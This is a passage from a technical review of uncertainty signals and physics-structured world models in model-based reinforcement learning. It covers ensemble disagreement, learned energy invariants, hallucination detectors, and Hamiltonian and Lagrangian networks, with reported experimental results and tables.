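The penalty can correct the planner's mistake in the earlier example, where 900 familiar plans were each worth 10 and 100 unfamiliar plans were each worth 8. The planner chose an unfamiliar plan because the highest estimate was about 13 for the unfamiliar plans and 11.6 for the familiar ones. Suppose u equals the typical size of the model's error, which is 0.5 for familiar plans and 2 for unfamiliar ones. With λ = 2, the highest scores become 10.6 for familiar plans and 9 for unfamiliar ones, so the planner chooses a familiar plan. But if u were also 0.5 for the unfamiliar plans, their highest score would be 12, and the planner would again choose an unfamiliar plan.

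Ensemble disagreement is still widely used. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the ensemble's variance at every imagined step and proves that, under certain conditions, this variance stays above zero outside the training data. The survey *World Models* (2026) also describes the opposite use, rewarding an agent for visiting states where the networks disagree so that it collects the missing data.

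### When disagreement falls and error grows

Berger and colleagues tested whether disagreement still tracks error in latent models. They trained Dreamer agents on four simulated tasks, with five training runs per task: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making a cheetah, a hopper and a walker move forward. They also trained five small networks alongside each world model to predict the next latent state, and used their disagreement as the uncertainty estimate. Finally, they added a decoder that converts latent states into the body's measured state. Adding it had a negligible effect on the agents' performance.

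For each trained model, the researchers selected the 10 starting states with the lowest disagreement and the 10 with the highest. From each state, they generated 10 rollouts of 50 steps, using the agent's policy to select actions. They then replayed the same actions in the simulator and measured the average distance between predicted and actual body positions.

The position error grew in rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starts. Disagreement stayed low after familiar starts, and after unfamiliar starts it began high but soon fell to the same level. Predicted rewards were also systematically too high, but they were accurate when the model received real frames along the way.

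Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect, in which the latent dynamics pull a rollout toward regions that the training data cover well. The five networks make similar predictions there, so disagreement falls even though the body's actual state is elsewhere. Such regions probably also contain the trained agent's best behaviour, which would explain the inflated rewards. By contrast, when an ensemble trained on measured states for a similar running task was rolled out from an unfamiliar start, the rollout became unstable and disagreement stayed high.

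The evidence for the attractor is weaker than the evidence for the mismatch. It comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which Berger and colleagues describe as qualitative. Part of the fall in disagreement may also come from how they chose the starting states, since states picked for extreme disagreement tend to lead to less extreme ones. This selection effect can't explain why the error grew from familiar starting states while disagreement stayed the same. Decoder error probably doesn't explain it either, because the same decoder gave accurate positions for familiar starting states when the model kept receiving real frames.

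*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) provides a partial check using five separately trained latent predictors. Disagreement among them had a rank correlation of 0.68 with prediction error when the actions came from a trained policy, but 0.03 when the actions were random. Predicted states moved toward the training data and away from the true trajectories, as in Berger and colleagues' account, but the full attractor pattern that Vakalis specified in advance did not appear.

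Rollouts don't always return to familiar states. In *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that 40-step rollouts with random actions drifted far outside the experienced region. A trained policy steers toward states it visited in training, so the policy may account for some of the pull toward familiar states that Berger and colleagues observed.

Wen and colleagues also compared uncertainty signals when random actions replaced the real ones. They divided each signal's average under random actions by its average under the real actions, so 1 means no response. On DreamerV3, a latent ensemble scored between 0.91 and 1.04 across four tasks. On another world model, it scored 4.18 for the walker and 2.18 for the cheetah, so the lack of response is not universal. The ratio is a rough measure, because a signal with a large constant part can separate good from bad rollouts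 and still score close to 1.

Wen and colleagues' own method estimates how much training evidence supports each transition and converts it into a doubt between 0 and 1. Trust in a rollout is roughly the product of (1 − doubt) over all the steps so far. With a doubt of 0.05 per step, trust falls to about 0.46 after 15 steps, and it can't rise again even if the rollout returns to transitions that the training data supports well. In one test, discarding the least trusted fifth of imagined steps removed 32 percent of the prediction error, against 19 percent when the ranking used only each step's own doubt. Discarding the deepest steps worked about as well, but among steps at the same depth, discarding the least trusted still removed up to 23 percent of the error.

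Accumulated trust shows whether a rollout has passed through unfamiliar states, but not whether its current state is physically possible. Comparing the current energy with the starting energy tests physical possibility, though it can't show whether the rollout passed through unfamiliar states. Suppose a world model was trained mostly on 60-degree pendulum swings, and a rollout starts from a 30-degree swing with 1.3 J of energy. If the latent dynamics pull the rollout toward the familiar 60-degree swing, it ends with 4.9 J. Disagreement falls as the rollout approaches that swing, but the energy residual rises to 3.6 J and stays there.

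Nobody appears to have tested an invariant on the rollouts that Berger and colleagues studied. The closest experiments use pendulums, and researchers must first work out the energy from a latent vector whose components are unlabelled.

### Searching for a conserved quantity

Bao trained DreamerV3 world models on 204 short videos of a frictionless pendulum, without actions or physical labels. Bao then froze the models and used 52 further videos to search their latent states for a quantity that behaves like energy.

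The first step was to reduce the latent state to 12 coordinates, z, along the directions in which it varies most. Bao then considered every polynomial in these coordinates up to degree four:

C(z) = a · φ(z).

Here φ(z) lists the 1,819 possible products of up to four coordinates, and the vector a lists their coefficients. The formula needs this flexibility because energy depends on the square of the speed and the cosine of the angle, and the latent coordinates distort both in an unknown way.

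Bao scored each candidate invariant by the ratio of its average variance within a trajectory to its total variance. If a quantity stays near 1, 3 and 5 in three trajectories, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each, its variance is 0.01 within trajectories and about 2.68 in total, so the ratio is 0.004. A quantity that covers the same range in every trajectory has a ratio near 1.

Let W be the average covariance matrix of the 1,819 products within a trajectory, and T their covariance matrix over all the data. The ratio is then

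aᵀWa / aᵀTa.

Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives the generalized eigenvalue problem

Wa = λTa.

Each eigenvalue λ equals the ratio for its eigenvector a, so one calculation ranks the solutions from most to least conserved.

The top of this ranking doesn't single out energy, because the square of the energy is just as constant. Bao therefore combined the eight best solutions and looked for a C that also fits the way the model moves. If F is the change in z over one model step, Hamilton's equations suggest that

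F ≈ B∇C, with Bᵀ = −B.

In two dimensions, such a matrix turns the gradient of C by 90 degrees and rescales it, so the state moves along a level set of C, as it does when a real pendulum conserves energy. This second criterion mainly made the result more consistent. The average correlation with energy was 0.950 when choosing by the variance ratio alone and 0.973 with the joint method.

The three trained models gave correlations of 0.967, 0.973 and 0.975 with the textbook energy, which Bao calculated only after the search. This energy is an imperfect reference because of the simulator's 12 percent oscillation.

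High correlations alone are weak evidence of learning. Bao ran the same search on six untrained models, and their correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.91. Even a network with random weights can retain the bob's angle and speed, and a flexible polynomial can then approximate energy from them. Training made the result reliable across models, but the search could often recover energy without it.

A second control used three models trained on a damped pendulum, which loses 17 percent of its energy per swing period and has no useful invariant. The search found none in these models. Its best candidates had variance ratios of at least 0.98 on held-out data, compared with 0.012 or less for the frictionless models, so the search doesn't produce a conserved-looking quantity from just any latent vector.

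### Pulling a rollout back to its level set

When the models received real frames, C stayed almost constant. When they ran on their own predictions, it drifted. Bao tested whether this drift contributes to the prediction error by correcting the latent state at every imagined step:

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C(z) / ‖∇C(z)‖².

C₀ is the initial value and α is the correction strength. Dividing by the squared length of the gradient makes the step the right size to first order, so α = 1 would remove nearly all of a small deviation.

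The formula is easier to follow in physical coordinates. In the earlier rollout, the pendulum passed the bottom at 3.5 m/s with 1.225 J too much energy. At that point the gradient of energy with respect to speed is 3.5, so the full correction lowers the speed by 1.225 / 3.5 = 0.35 m/s, to 3.15 m/s, compared with the correct speed of 3.13 m/s. With α = 0.4, the strongest setting Bao used, one correction lowers the speed only to 3.36 m/s.

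Over 50 imagined steps, the correction reduced the pixel error by 2.9, 3.3 and 3.5 percent in the three models. For comparison, Bao held random polynomials constant in the same way, using the same 20 for each model, and these increased the error by a median of 54 percent. Applying the correction to the damped models changed their error by only 0.5 percent.

In two of the models, none of the random polynomials did better than the energy-like one. In the third, 7 of the 20 random polynomials reduced the error, the best by 21.9 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for the energy-like one. Bao doesn't know why. The comparison suggests that most of this model's correctable error had little to do with energy. The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain because Bao fitted C and measured the effect on the same 52 videos.

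Bao also tested whether drift could warn of degrading rollouts. The accumulated deviation of C explained 18.7 percent of the variation in how much rollouts degraded (a correlation of about 0.43), while a curve fitted to elapsed time explained 2.1 percent. If accumulated drift and degradation were both normally distributed, the rollout with more drift would also be the more degraded one in about 64 percent of pairs. This is similar to the weakest air-flow result, but Bao compared the signal with elapsed time, and the tests of accumulated residuals in fluids did not.

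These results come from a single pendulum without motors or contact, and from models trained much less than Dreamer agents usually are. If the pendulum had a motor, a correction that held C constant would remove real effects of the agent's actions.

### Checking the decoded state instead

A correlation of 0.97 on real video also doesn't guarantee that C tracks physical energy once a rollout leaves the states used in the search. Wang (2026) points out in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* that a latent model can hold an internal quantity constant while the true energy drifts. In one model of two orbiting bodies, the learned energy was nearly constant but didn't match the real energy and angular momentum.

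Wang's solution is to decode each latent state into a position and momentum, then put these into the textbook energy formula. If each model step changes the decoded energy by at most δ, the error after n steps is at most

starting error + readout error + nδ.

With a tolerance of 1 J, starting and readout errors of 0.2 J each, and a drift of 0.05 J per step, the guarantee holds for 12 steps. If the readout error were 0.8 J, there would be no guarantee, even with the same latent dynamics.

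On pendulum video, Wang compared ordinary latent models with ones trained to keep a learned quantity constant. The guarantee covered at least one step in 9 of 10 training runs with the learned quantity and in 4 of 10 without it. The calculation excluded the small share of states where the readout was unstable (at most 2.3 percent for the models with the learned quantity). The guaranteed horizons are far too short for planning. The true energy was not used in training, so it could serve as an independent check.

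Berger and colleagues' experiments already include a decoder for the body's measured state and a simulator with known masses and motors, which are most of what such a check requires. The pole on a cart would be the simplest task to start with, because nothing hits the ground. In the running tasks, contact removes an uncertain amount of energy, so only the one-sided check would apply. The decisive test would be whether the energy residual stays high after disagreement has fallen, and whether it ranks rollouts by position error better than the step number does.

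### Where hallucinations begin

An energy check is of little use if the decoder renders the wrong scene. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a 350-million-parameter model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks and traced its failures to three stages.

The first failure is in perception. Given an unfamiliar maze, the model may reconstruct the agent and goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze it saw in training. An impenetrability check on the decoded image would then use the wrong walls. The second failure is in the response to actions, where the model predicts much the same future whatever the agent does. That future can be physically ordinary, so a plausibility check may miss the failure. The third appears over longer rollouts, as when the ball in Pong jumps back into play after a point. An object-permanence or speed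 check should catch the jump.

Hansen and Wang developed three warning signals that don't require knowing the true outcome. The first decodes a predicted latent state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how far the result is from the original prediction. The second measures how much the prediction changes during the last steps of noise removal, and the third measures how much it varies with the initial noise. They divide all three by the typical amount of motion in the scene, because every signal is higher in busy scenes.

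On held-out video from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 in size with rollout quality. The AUROCs for identifying two kinds of failure were:

| Signal | Actions ignored | Scene diverges |
|---|---|---|
| Decode and re-encode | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Change during noise removal | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Variation with initial noise | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
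| Distance to nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The amount of motion identifies diverging scenes almost as well as the three signals do, probably because of how Hansen and Wang define divergence. They count a rollout as diverging if it is no more accurate than repeating the last real frame, which is hard to beat when little moves. The signals also rise in scenes with little motion because they have motion in the denominator. The correlation of 0.80 uses the same comparison with the last real frame, so it may also overstate how well the signals detect wrong physics.

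Hansen and Wang argue that hallucination depends mainly on data coverage. Their experiments with different training data support this claim better than the table does, where the two direct measures of coverage are mostly weaker predictors than the internal signals. Sampling every task equally instead of every frame raised their measure of the model's sensitivity to actions by 0.29. Training the dynamics model for the same number of steps with the original sampling raised it by only 0.02, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

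They also collected 50 episodes for each of 10 new tasks and planned with the retrained models:

| Data collected on the new tasks | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| No movement | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to raise the re-encoding signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 0.390 |

All rows except the first and last used the same amount of data, so which states and actions the data covered mattered. Random actions also made the predicted video much more accurate, but the planning score fell from 0.276 to 0.228. The scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

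### Locating the wrong part of a prediction

A single score for a whole prediction doesn't show which object is wrong. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) used a latent model that represents an image as 196 patches, which let them locate errors within the scene. They tested it on two navigation tasks, one with a wall and one with a maze.

One method takes pairs of successive latent states from real trajectories, adds random noise to the second, and trains a network to predict the direction back toward the real state. The network is not trained on the world model's predictions. When it is applied to one, its output, called the score, points toward states that can follow the current one. For small noise of size σ, a prediction at distance r from the nearest such state has a score of length about r/σ², so multiplying the score by σ² gives the correction. With r = 0.02 and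 σ = 0.1, the score has length about 2 and the correction has length about 0.02.

Alrasheed and colleagues use the length of the score to warn of hallucinations, and its length at each patch to locate the error. They counted predictions with above-median error as hallucinations. The AUROC was 0.80 for the wall task and 0.69 for the maze, compared with 0.65 and 0.63 for a simpler measure of how typical the prediction is. Locating the wrong patches worked better in the maze, where the error is concentrated around the small moving agent. In long rollouts, the fifth of patches where the score was longest contained over 80 percent of the error.

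The network can be trained without error labels, but Alrasheed and colleagues standardize its scores using predictions known to be correct. Setting a similar alarm threshold would therefore require some real outcomes.

Following the score reduced the error of single-step predictions by 6.4 percent in the wall task and 3.0 percent in the maze. Almost every prediction improved, but only slightly, because the method can't correct a prediction that has moved to another reachable state. For example, if the agent should turn left but the model predicts a right turn, both outcomes are possible from the same starting point. The network doesn't use the action, and a separate test of whether the action matched the predicted movement performed at chance (AUROC 0.49).

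### What each signal can detect

| Signal | Rises when | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Training data leave the next step uncertain | Errors carried into familiar states, and errors all the networks share |
| Accumulated loss of trust | Earlier steps lacked training evidence | Wrong predictions that seem well supported |
| Decode and re-encode | The decoded image does not map back to the same latent state | A consistent image of the wrong scene |
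| MEND score | The next state appears unreachable from the current one | Reachable states that the action would not produce |
| Bao's learned invariant | A conserved latent quantity leaves its starting value | Errors along the level set, and energy changes it does not track |
| Decoded physical energy | Energy changes without enough work to explain it | Errors along the level set, and mistakes by the decoder |

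Nobody has run all these signals on the same rollouts, and their published scores aren't comparable. An AUROC for finding the worse half of single-step predictions is weak evidence of how a signal would perform over 50 steps.

Combining signals does not always help either. Vakalis averaged disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data, which slightly improved the ranking of errors in one family of models. With the same weights, the average did worse than disagreement alone on two other families. Both signals measure familiarity, so they may fail in the same cases. Combining disagreement with an energy residual is more promising because the residual uses information from outside the training data.

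One of Vakalis's experiments shows an error that an energy check might catch and a comparison of latent states could miss. In three models of the simulated cheetah, a change in the action moved the latent state in nearly the right direction overall. But the part of that movement that encoded the cheetah's speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and almost unrelated to the real change in speed. Five models of another design didn't show this severe distortion, though their predictions were still worse than the real outcomes read through the same decoder.

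Suppose the motors of a 10 kg runner do 5 J of work, just enough to raise its speed from 5 to 5.1 m/s. If the model predicts 5.2 m/s, the runner gains about 10 J, and a work-energy balance shows a surplus of 5 J. If the model instead predicts a slowdown to 4.9 m/s, ground friction could account for the missing energy, so a one-sided check, which flags only surpluses, would pass the rollout.

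## Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks as a partial remedy

Checking the runner's energy would matter less if the world model couldn't add energy beyond what the motors supply. Bao found an energy-like quantity in a Dreamer model, but nothing in the model prevented that quantity from drifting. Hamiltonian and Lagrangian networks instead learn an energy function and calculate the motion from it. This prevents the learned energy from drifting, apart from small errors due to time steps, but the true energy can still drift.

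### Deriving motion from a learned energy

Hamiltonian mechanics describes a system by its positions q, its momenta p and a function H(q, p), which for most mechanical systems is the total energy. Hamilton's equations give the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For the earlier pendulum, with a 1 kg bob and a 1 m rod, the position is the angle θ, and the angular momentum p numerically equals the angular velocity. The energy is H = ½p² + 9.8(1 − cos θ), so Hamilton's equations give dθ/dt = p and dp/dt = −9.8 sin θ, the usual equations of motion for a pendulum.

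Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, replaced the textbook H with a neural network that takes q and p and outputs a single number. Differentiating that number with respect to the inputs gives the predicted rates of change. Training minimizes their distance from the recorded rates:

‖∂H/∂p − dq/dt‖ + ‖∂H/∂q + dp/dt‖.

The training data contain no energy values. The learned H is nevertheless constant along every predicted trajectory, by the chain rule:

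dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(dq/dt) + (∂H/∂p)(dp/dt)

= (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

This proof holds for any smooth function H, even one from an untrained network, so a constant learned energy is no evidence that the network has learned anything.

Greydanus and colleagues compared these networks with plain ones of the same size that predict the rates of change directly. All figures in the table are squared errors in thousandths:

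| System | Rates of change, plain | Rates of change, Hamiltonian | True energy, plain | True energy, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 37 | 36 | 170 | 0.38 |
| Pendulum | 35 | 36 | 42 | 25 |
| Real pendulum, slight friction | 2.2 | 6.0 | 390 | 14 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 63 | 0.039 |
| Three bodies | 380 | 490 | 110,000 | 42 |
| Pendulum in images | 17 | 18 | 9.3 | 0.15 |

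The Hamiltonian network always had the smaller energy error, but it was clearly better at predicting rates of change only for two bodies. With three bodies, its energy error was more than 2,000 times smaller than the other network's, yet Greydanus and colleagues report that both networks struggled to model the motion. Energy error alone would have greatly overstated how well the Hamiltonian network performed.

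### Motors and unknown momenta

Momenta can be hard to obtain. In a double pendulum, the momentum of the upper joint depends on the velocities of both joints and the angle between them, so one can't calculate it by multiplying a velocity by a fixed mass. *On Neural Differential Equations* (2022) calls this a weakness of the Hamiltonian approach, because recorded data may not be in the coordinates that Hamilton's equations require.

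A Lagrangian network needs only positions and velocities. The Lagrangian L is kinetic energy minus potential energy, and the motion follows from the Euler-Lagrange equation,

d/dt (∂L/∂v) − ∂L/∂q = τ,

where v is the velocity and τ the motor torques. Lutter, Ritter and Peters (2019), in *Deep Lagrangian Networks*, applied it to robot arms. The kinetic energy of connected rigid bodies is ½vᵀM(q)v, where the mass matrix M(q) describes how hard each joint is to accelerate and how the joints affect each other. The network outputs a triangular matrix A(q) with a positive diagonal, and M is the product AAᵀ. This guarantees that any motion has positive kinetic energy and that M has an inverse. A separate output gives the gravitational torque g(q). Solving for the acceleration gives

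dv/dt = M(q)⁻¹ [τ − c(q, v) − g(q)],

where c contains the centrifugal and Coriolis terms, which follow from the derivatives of M. For the single pendulum, M = 1 and c = 0, so the acceleration is τ − 9.8 sin θ.

Because Lutter and colleagues learned g directly, nothing ensures that it is the gradient of a potential energy, and without one there may be no conserved energy. Ramesh and Ravindran instead learned the potential energy V(q) and calculated g from it. A later paper on the same family, *Combining Physics and Deep Learning to learn Continuous-Time Dynamics Models* (2021), also learns the system's energy with two networks. With a learned potential, differentiating ½vᵀMv + V gives

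dE/dt = v · τ,

so the learned energy changes exactly as fast as the motors do work. The network satisfies the work-energy balance without any penalty in its training loss.

Cranmer, Greydanus and colleagues (2020), in *Lagrangian Neural Networks*, dropped the assumption about kinetic energy and let one network represent the whole Lagrangian. Without motors, the acceleration is

(∂²L/∂v²)⁻¹ [∂L/∂q − (∂²L/∂q∂v) v].

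Lagrangian networks can model systems such as particles near the speed of light, but they require inverting a matrix of the network's second derivatives, which may not have an inverse. On a double pendulum, a Lagrangian network and a plain one reached almost the same training loss, but over 100 steps the Lagrangian network's average energy error was 0.4 percent of the maximum potential energy, compared with 8 percent for the plain network. On a relativistic particle, a Hamiltonian network failed when given velocity instead of the correct momentum, while the Lagrangian network succeeded.

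The learned energy may not be in joules. As Lutter and colleagues point out, multiplying a Lagrangian by a constant doesn't change the unforced motion. Recorded torques fix the scale, because a robot with twice the mass needs twice the torque to move the same way. *Lagrangian and Hamiltonian Neural Networks With a Dissipative System* (2026) reports another ambiguity, in which the learned Lagrangian has an extra term that makes it look wrong but doesn't change the equations of motion.

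### What a symplectic integrator adds

These proofs assume continuous time, but a rollout advances in steps. With explicit Euler steps, even a perfect Hamiltonian network would gain energy, as in the earlier pendulum example. A symplectic integrator avoids this growth. The usual choice is leapfrog, which takes each step of length h in three parts:

1. Change the momentum by half a step, using the force at the old position.
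2. Change the position by a full step, using the new momentum.
3. Change the momentum by another half step, using the force at the new position.

For small swings of the pendulum with h = 0.01 seconds, the energy then oscillates by about 0.025 percent and doesn't grow. Each part of the step may stretch a patch of starting states on a graph of momentum against position, but it leaves the patch's area unchanged, so the states can't all spiral outward or settle into a smaller region. This would rule out a strong form of the attractor effect that Berger and colleagues proposed, in which the dynamics draw many rollouts into a few familiar states.

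Leapfrog nearly preserves a quantity close to the energy. Wang and colleagues state that, for a learned energy, this quantity stays almost constant for a time that grows exponentially as the step size h shrinks, provided that the learned energy is smooth, h is small, and the trajectory stays in a bounded region.

### Why the true energy can still drift

Suppose a Hamiltonian network learns a pendulum correctly except that its gravity is 10 m/s² instead of 9.8. If a 1 kg bob on a 1 m pendulum is released from rest at 60 degrees, its learned energy stays at 5 J, so it reaches the bottom at √10 = 3.16 m/s. Its true energy there is 5 J, up from 4.9 J at release. The extra 0.1 J disappears on the way up because the pendulum keeps returning to the same states. A system that keeps reaching new states may have a much larger error if the learned and true energies differ more in those states.

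Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, derive a bound for any model. If the predicted rates of change are wrong by at most δ, the error in the true energy after time T is at most

T × δ × (the largest gradient of H).

Hamiltonian networks keep a function close to H constant, but this does not guarantee a better bound. Training fits only the gradient of that function, and small gradient errors can add up to a large error in the energy difference between two distant states.

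Their experiments compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which are ordinary networks that predict rates of change and leave the time-stepping to an integrator. The test systems were chains of pendulums and pendulums on springs, with rollouts 20 times as long as those in training. The energy error grew roughly linearly for both types of network. The Hamiltonian networks had more accurate rollouts, but among rollouts with the same state error, they violated energy conservation as much as the neural ODEs did.

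### Three-body gravity over 2,000 steps

Wang and colleagues tested much longer rollouts in September 2026. Besides the plain network from the first section, they trained four others of about the same size on single steps of three-body motion. Two were plain networks with an added penalty of λ times the squared change in true energy at each step, calculated with the correct masses and law of gravity. The fourth was a neural ODE, and the fifth used a learned Hamiltonian with leapfrog steps. The table shows median energy drift relative to the starting energy, averaged over three training runs:

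| Model | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 2,000 steps | Non-finite rollouts, of 192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 |
| Energy penalty, λ = 1 | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 |
| Energy penalty, λ = 100 | 0.011 | 0.33 | 56 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | about 1,800 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
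| Symplectic | 0.40 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 7.1 | 0 |

At 100 steps, the heavily penalized model has by far the lowest drift. At 0.011, it is about the same as the reference simulator's own drift, so no sensible threshold would have flagged it. A threshold of 0.1 would have passed this model and the neural ODE but rejected the symplectic model, the only one whose drift stayed below 10. Low drift early in a rollout therefore doesn't guarantee low drift later. The penalty acts only on states in the training data, so once a rollout leaves them, nothing in the model prevents the energy from growing.

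The early figures matter more for a planner that looks only 16 steps ahead. Even at 2,000 steps, the symplectic model is stable but inaccurate. A drift of 7.1 means the energy is wrong by about seven times its starting value. The squared error in the state was 10 to 14 times the variance of the true states, so predicting the average state at every step would have been more accurate. In a variant of this model, training on short rollouts reduced the 2,000-step drift from 4.4 to 1.9.

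In a separate experiment with coupled oscillators, Wang and colleagues added a small component to the training forces that does net work around a closed loop, which a conservative force can't do. An unrestricted model can learn this component, and its rollouts then gain or lose energy on every cycle. Hamiltonian structure prevents the model from learning it. When the component made up 10 percent of the force, the unrestricted model's energy error reached 4.3, compared with about 0.0008 for the Hamiltonian model. Without the added component, both models had errors of 0.002 or less.

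### Conserving energy under the wrong law

Wang and colleagues had trained the models only on bodies that attract each other, with the strength of gravity G as an input. They then set G to negative values, which should make the bodies repel. The symplectic model's rollouts remained stable, but in every test they were closer to the attractive trajectories than to the repulsive ones.

A different design, which writes the potential energy as G × U(q) and learns only U, did follow the new law, because changing the sign of G reverses every force. Its squared error was between 0.03 and 0.18 times the variance of the true states, compared with about 2.7 for the ordinary symplectic model. Wang and colleagues conclude that conserving energy produces stability, that building in the dependence on G produces transfer, and that neither produces the other's effect. Their oscillator experiment is better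 evidence that the built-in dependence works without conservation, because every model there stayed bounded, whereas the three-body model that tested this diverged. At an unseen negative coupling, the oscillator error was about 0.0035 with the built-in dependence and 0.985 without it.

The correct response comes from the designer's assumption about G. When the true force depended on G², the design that was linear in G fitted the training range almost as well (error 0.014) as the correct design (error 0.010), but it wrongly reversed the force at negative G.

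An energy check could catch the wrong law, but only if someone knew that the law had changed and updated the check's formula. Repelling bodies should slow down as they approach each other, because their potential energy rises. In the model's rollout they speed up, so kinetic and potential energy both increase, and the total energy under the correct formula grows.

### Tests with an optimizer in the loop

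Ramesh and Ravindran (2022) were among the first to train a reinforcement learning agent inside such a model. They used a Dreamer-style method on seven simulated systems without friction or contact, with either a plain network or a Lagrangian one as the world model. For comparison, they also trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that learns without a world model. They ran every method five times. Each episode has 1,000 steps and a maximum return of 1,000.

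They also measured how fast nearby trajectories separate under the trained policies. The separation changes roughly as exp(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, so errors grow when λ is positive and shrink when it is negative.

| System | Lyapunov exponent | Rollout error, plain | Rollout error, Lagrangian | Return, plain | Return, Lagrangian | Return, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −0.01 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 943 | 943 | 943 |
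| Pendulum | −0.08 | 0.69 | 0.11 | 787 | 787 | 787 |
| Pole on a cart | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 899 | 900 | 897 |
| Two poles on a cart | 0.32 | 2.62 | 0.97 | 786 | 828 | 802 |
| Acrobot | 0.43 | 4.90 | 2.21 | 765 | 912 | 818 |
| Three poles on a cart | 0.81 | 18.3 | 1.36 | 757 | 917 | 759 |
| Acrobot with a third link | 0.62 | 16.0 | 2.82 | 740 | 929 | 854 |

The learner with the Lagrangian model succeeded on the acrobot, a two-link arm that must swing up and balance with a motor only at the second joint, while the learner with the plain model failed. On the first three systems, the Lagrangian model cut rollout error to between a sixth and a third of the plain model's, but returns hardly changed. Returns improved only where small errors grow. The Lagrangian version also needed less experience on every system. On the acrobot it needed 0.5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the plain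 model and 10 million for SAC.

On all seven systems, the Lagrangian model's imagined trajectories also had a much smaller energy error, measured against the work done by the motors. But the Lagrangian model was more accurate in general, so this doesn't show that conserving energy caused the higher returns. Ramesh and Ravindran didn't compare the returns predicted in the model with those received in the simulator, so it is unclear how much of the plain model's failures came from exploitation and how much from a training signal too noisy to learn from.

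In a small test in the 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, a planner searched each three-body model for the push with the best predicted result, and the researchers then applied that push in the true simulator. With the structured models, the actual result was close to the prediction. The plain network had the lowest predicted error and the highest actual error, as one would expect if the planner were exploiting the model. However, the confidence intervals for the actual errors overlap, so the test supports the claim that structured models better predict a plan's result, but not that they improve control.

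### Which part of the design does the work

Gruver and colleagues tested separately the features that a Hamiltonian network combines. Adding a penalty to push a neural ODE toward symplectic dynamics did not consistently improve long rollouts. They then changed the neural ODE so that velocity sets the rate of change of position and the network predicts only the acceleration. This second-order structure closed most of the gap to the Hamiltonian network without a built-in conserved energy.

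Some of the gap remained for chains of pendulums described by joint angles, where the formula for the energy is much simpler than those for the accelerations derived from it, and so easier to learn. The gap disappeared for pendulums on springs described in x and y coordinates, where both formulas are about equally complicated.

Gruver and colleagues also trained all three types on simulated MuJoCo robots, which have motors and touch the ground. The Hamiltonian networks predicted 200-step test rollouts worse than ordinary neural ODEs on every system, because they had trouble fitting even the training data. Neural ODEs with second-order structure did best.

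These results suggest another possible explanation for Ramesh and Ravindran's gains. Their plain network predicted the next state directly, while their Lagrangian network predicted accelerations. A network that predicted accelerations without conserving anything would have been a useful control.

Gruver and colleagues' findings are easier to reconcile with the three-body results of Wang and colleagues, whose neural ODE drifted less than the symplectic model at 5 times the training length but far more at 25 times. Gruver and colleagues stopped at 20 times and tested different systems, so symplectic structure may matter mainly in rollouts longer than theirs.

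### Friction and contact

A Hamiltonian network can't represent friction, because its learned energy never falls. Greydanus and colleagues tested one on data from a real pendulum with a little friction, and its error in the rates of change was almost three times the plain network's. The Hamiltonian network kept the energy roughly constant while the real energy slowly decreased. A one-sided energy check would pass such a rollout.

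Port-Hamiltonian networks add terms for friction and outside forces:

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q − Rv + τ,

where v = ∂H/∂p is the velocity and the learned matrix R can't have negative eigenvalues. The learned energy then changes at the rate v · τ − vᵀRv, so friction can only remove energy. For the pendulum, R = 0.1 and an angular velocity of 3 radians per second give a loss of 0.9 J per second.

Wang and colleagues compared energy loss rates on three-body motion with drag and on a double pendulum in MuJoCo:

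| System | True rate | Port-Hamiltonian | Conserving network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three bodies, weak drag | −0.033 | −0.014 | about 0 |
| Three bodies, strong drag | −0.091 | −0.063 | about 0 |
| Double pendulum, linear friction | −2.03 | −1.97 | −0.38 |
| Double pendulum, quadratic friction | −2.26 | −2.20 | −1.59 |

The port-Hamiltonian model was accurate on the double pendulum but lost energy too slowly in the three-body system. The conserving network's rates for the double pendulum are based on true energy, which can fall while the learned energy stays constant. Modeling friction doesn't always require this much structure. On pendulums with drag, Gruver and colleagues' second-order neural ODE had far fewer parameters than a Hamiltonian network with added forcing terms and almost matched it.

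Contact is harder to model because velocities change almost instantly. On colliding discs, Wang and colleagues' symplectic model had an energy drift of 0.24 for soft collisions, 0.29 for stiff ones and 1.27 for instantaneous ones. Adding a learned bounce coefficient didn't help overall, and a model with freely learned impulses diverged. Most of the exploits described earlier, such as the jumping box and the impossible grasps, depend on contact or friction, so networks that handle only frictionless, contact-free motion would not have prevented them.

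### Learning the coordinates from images

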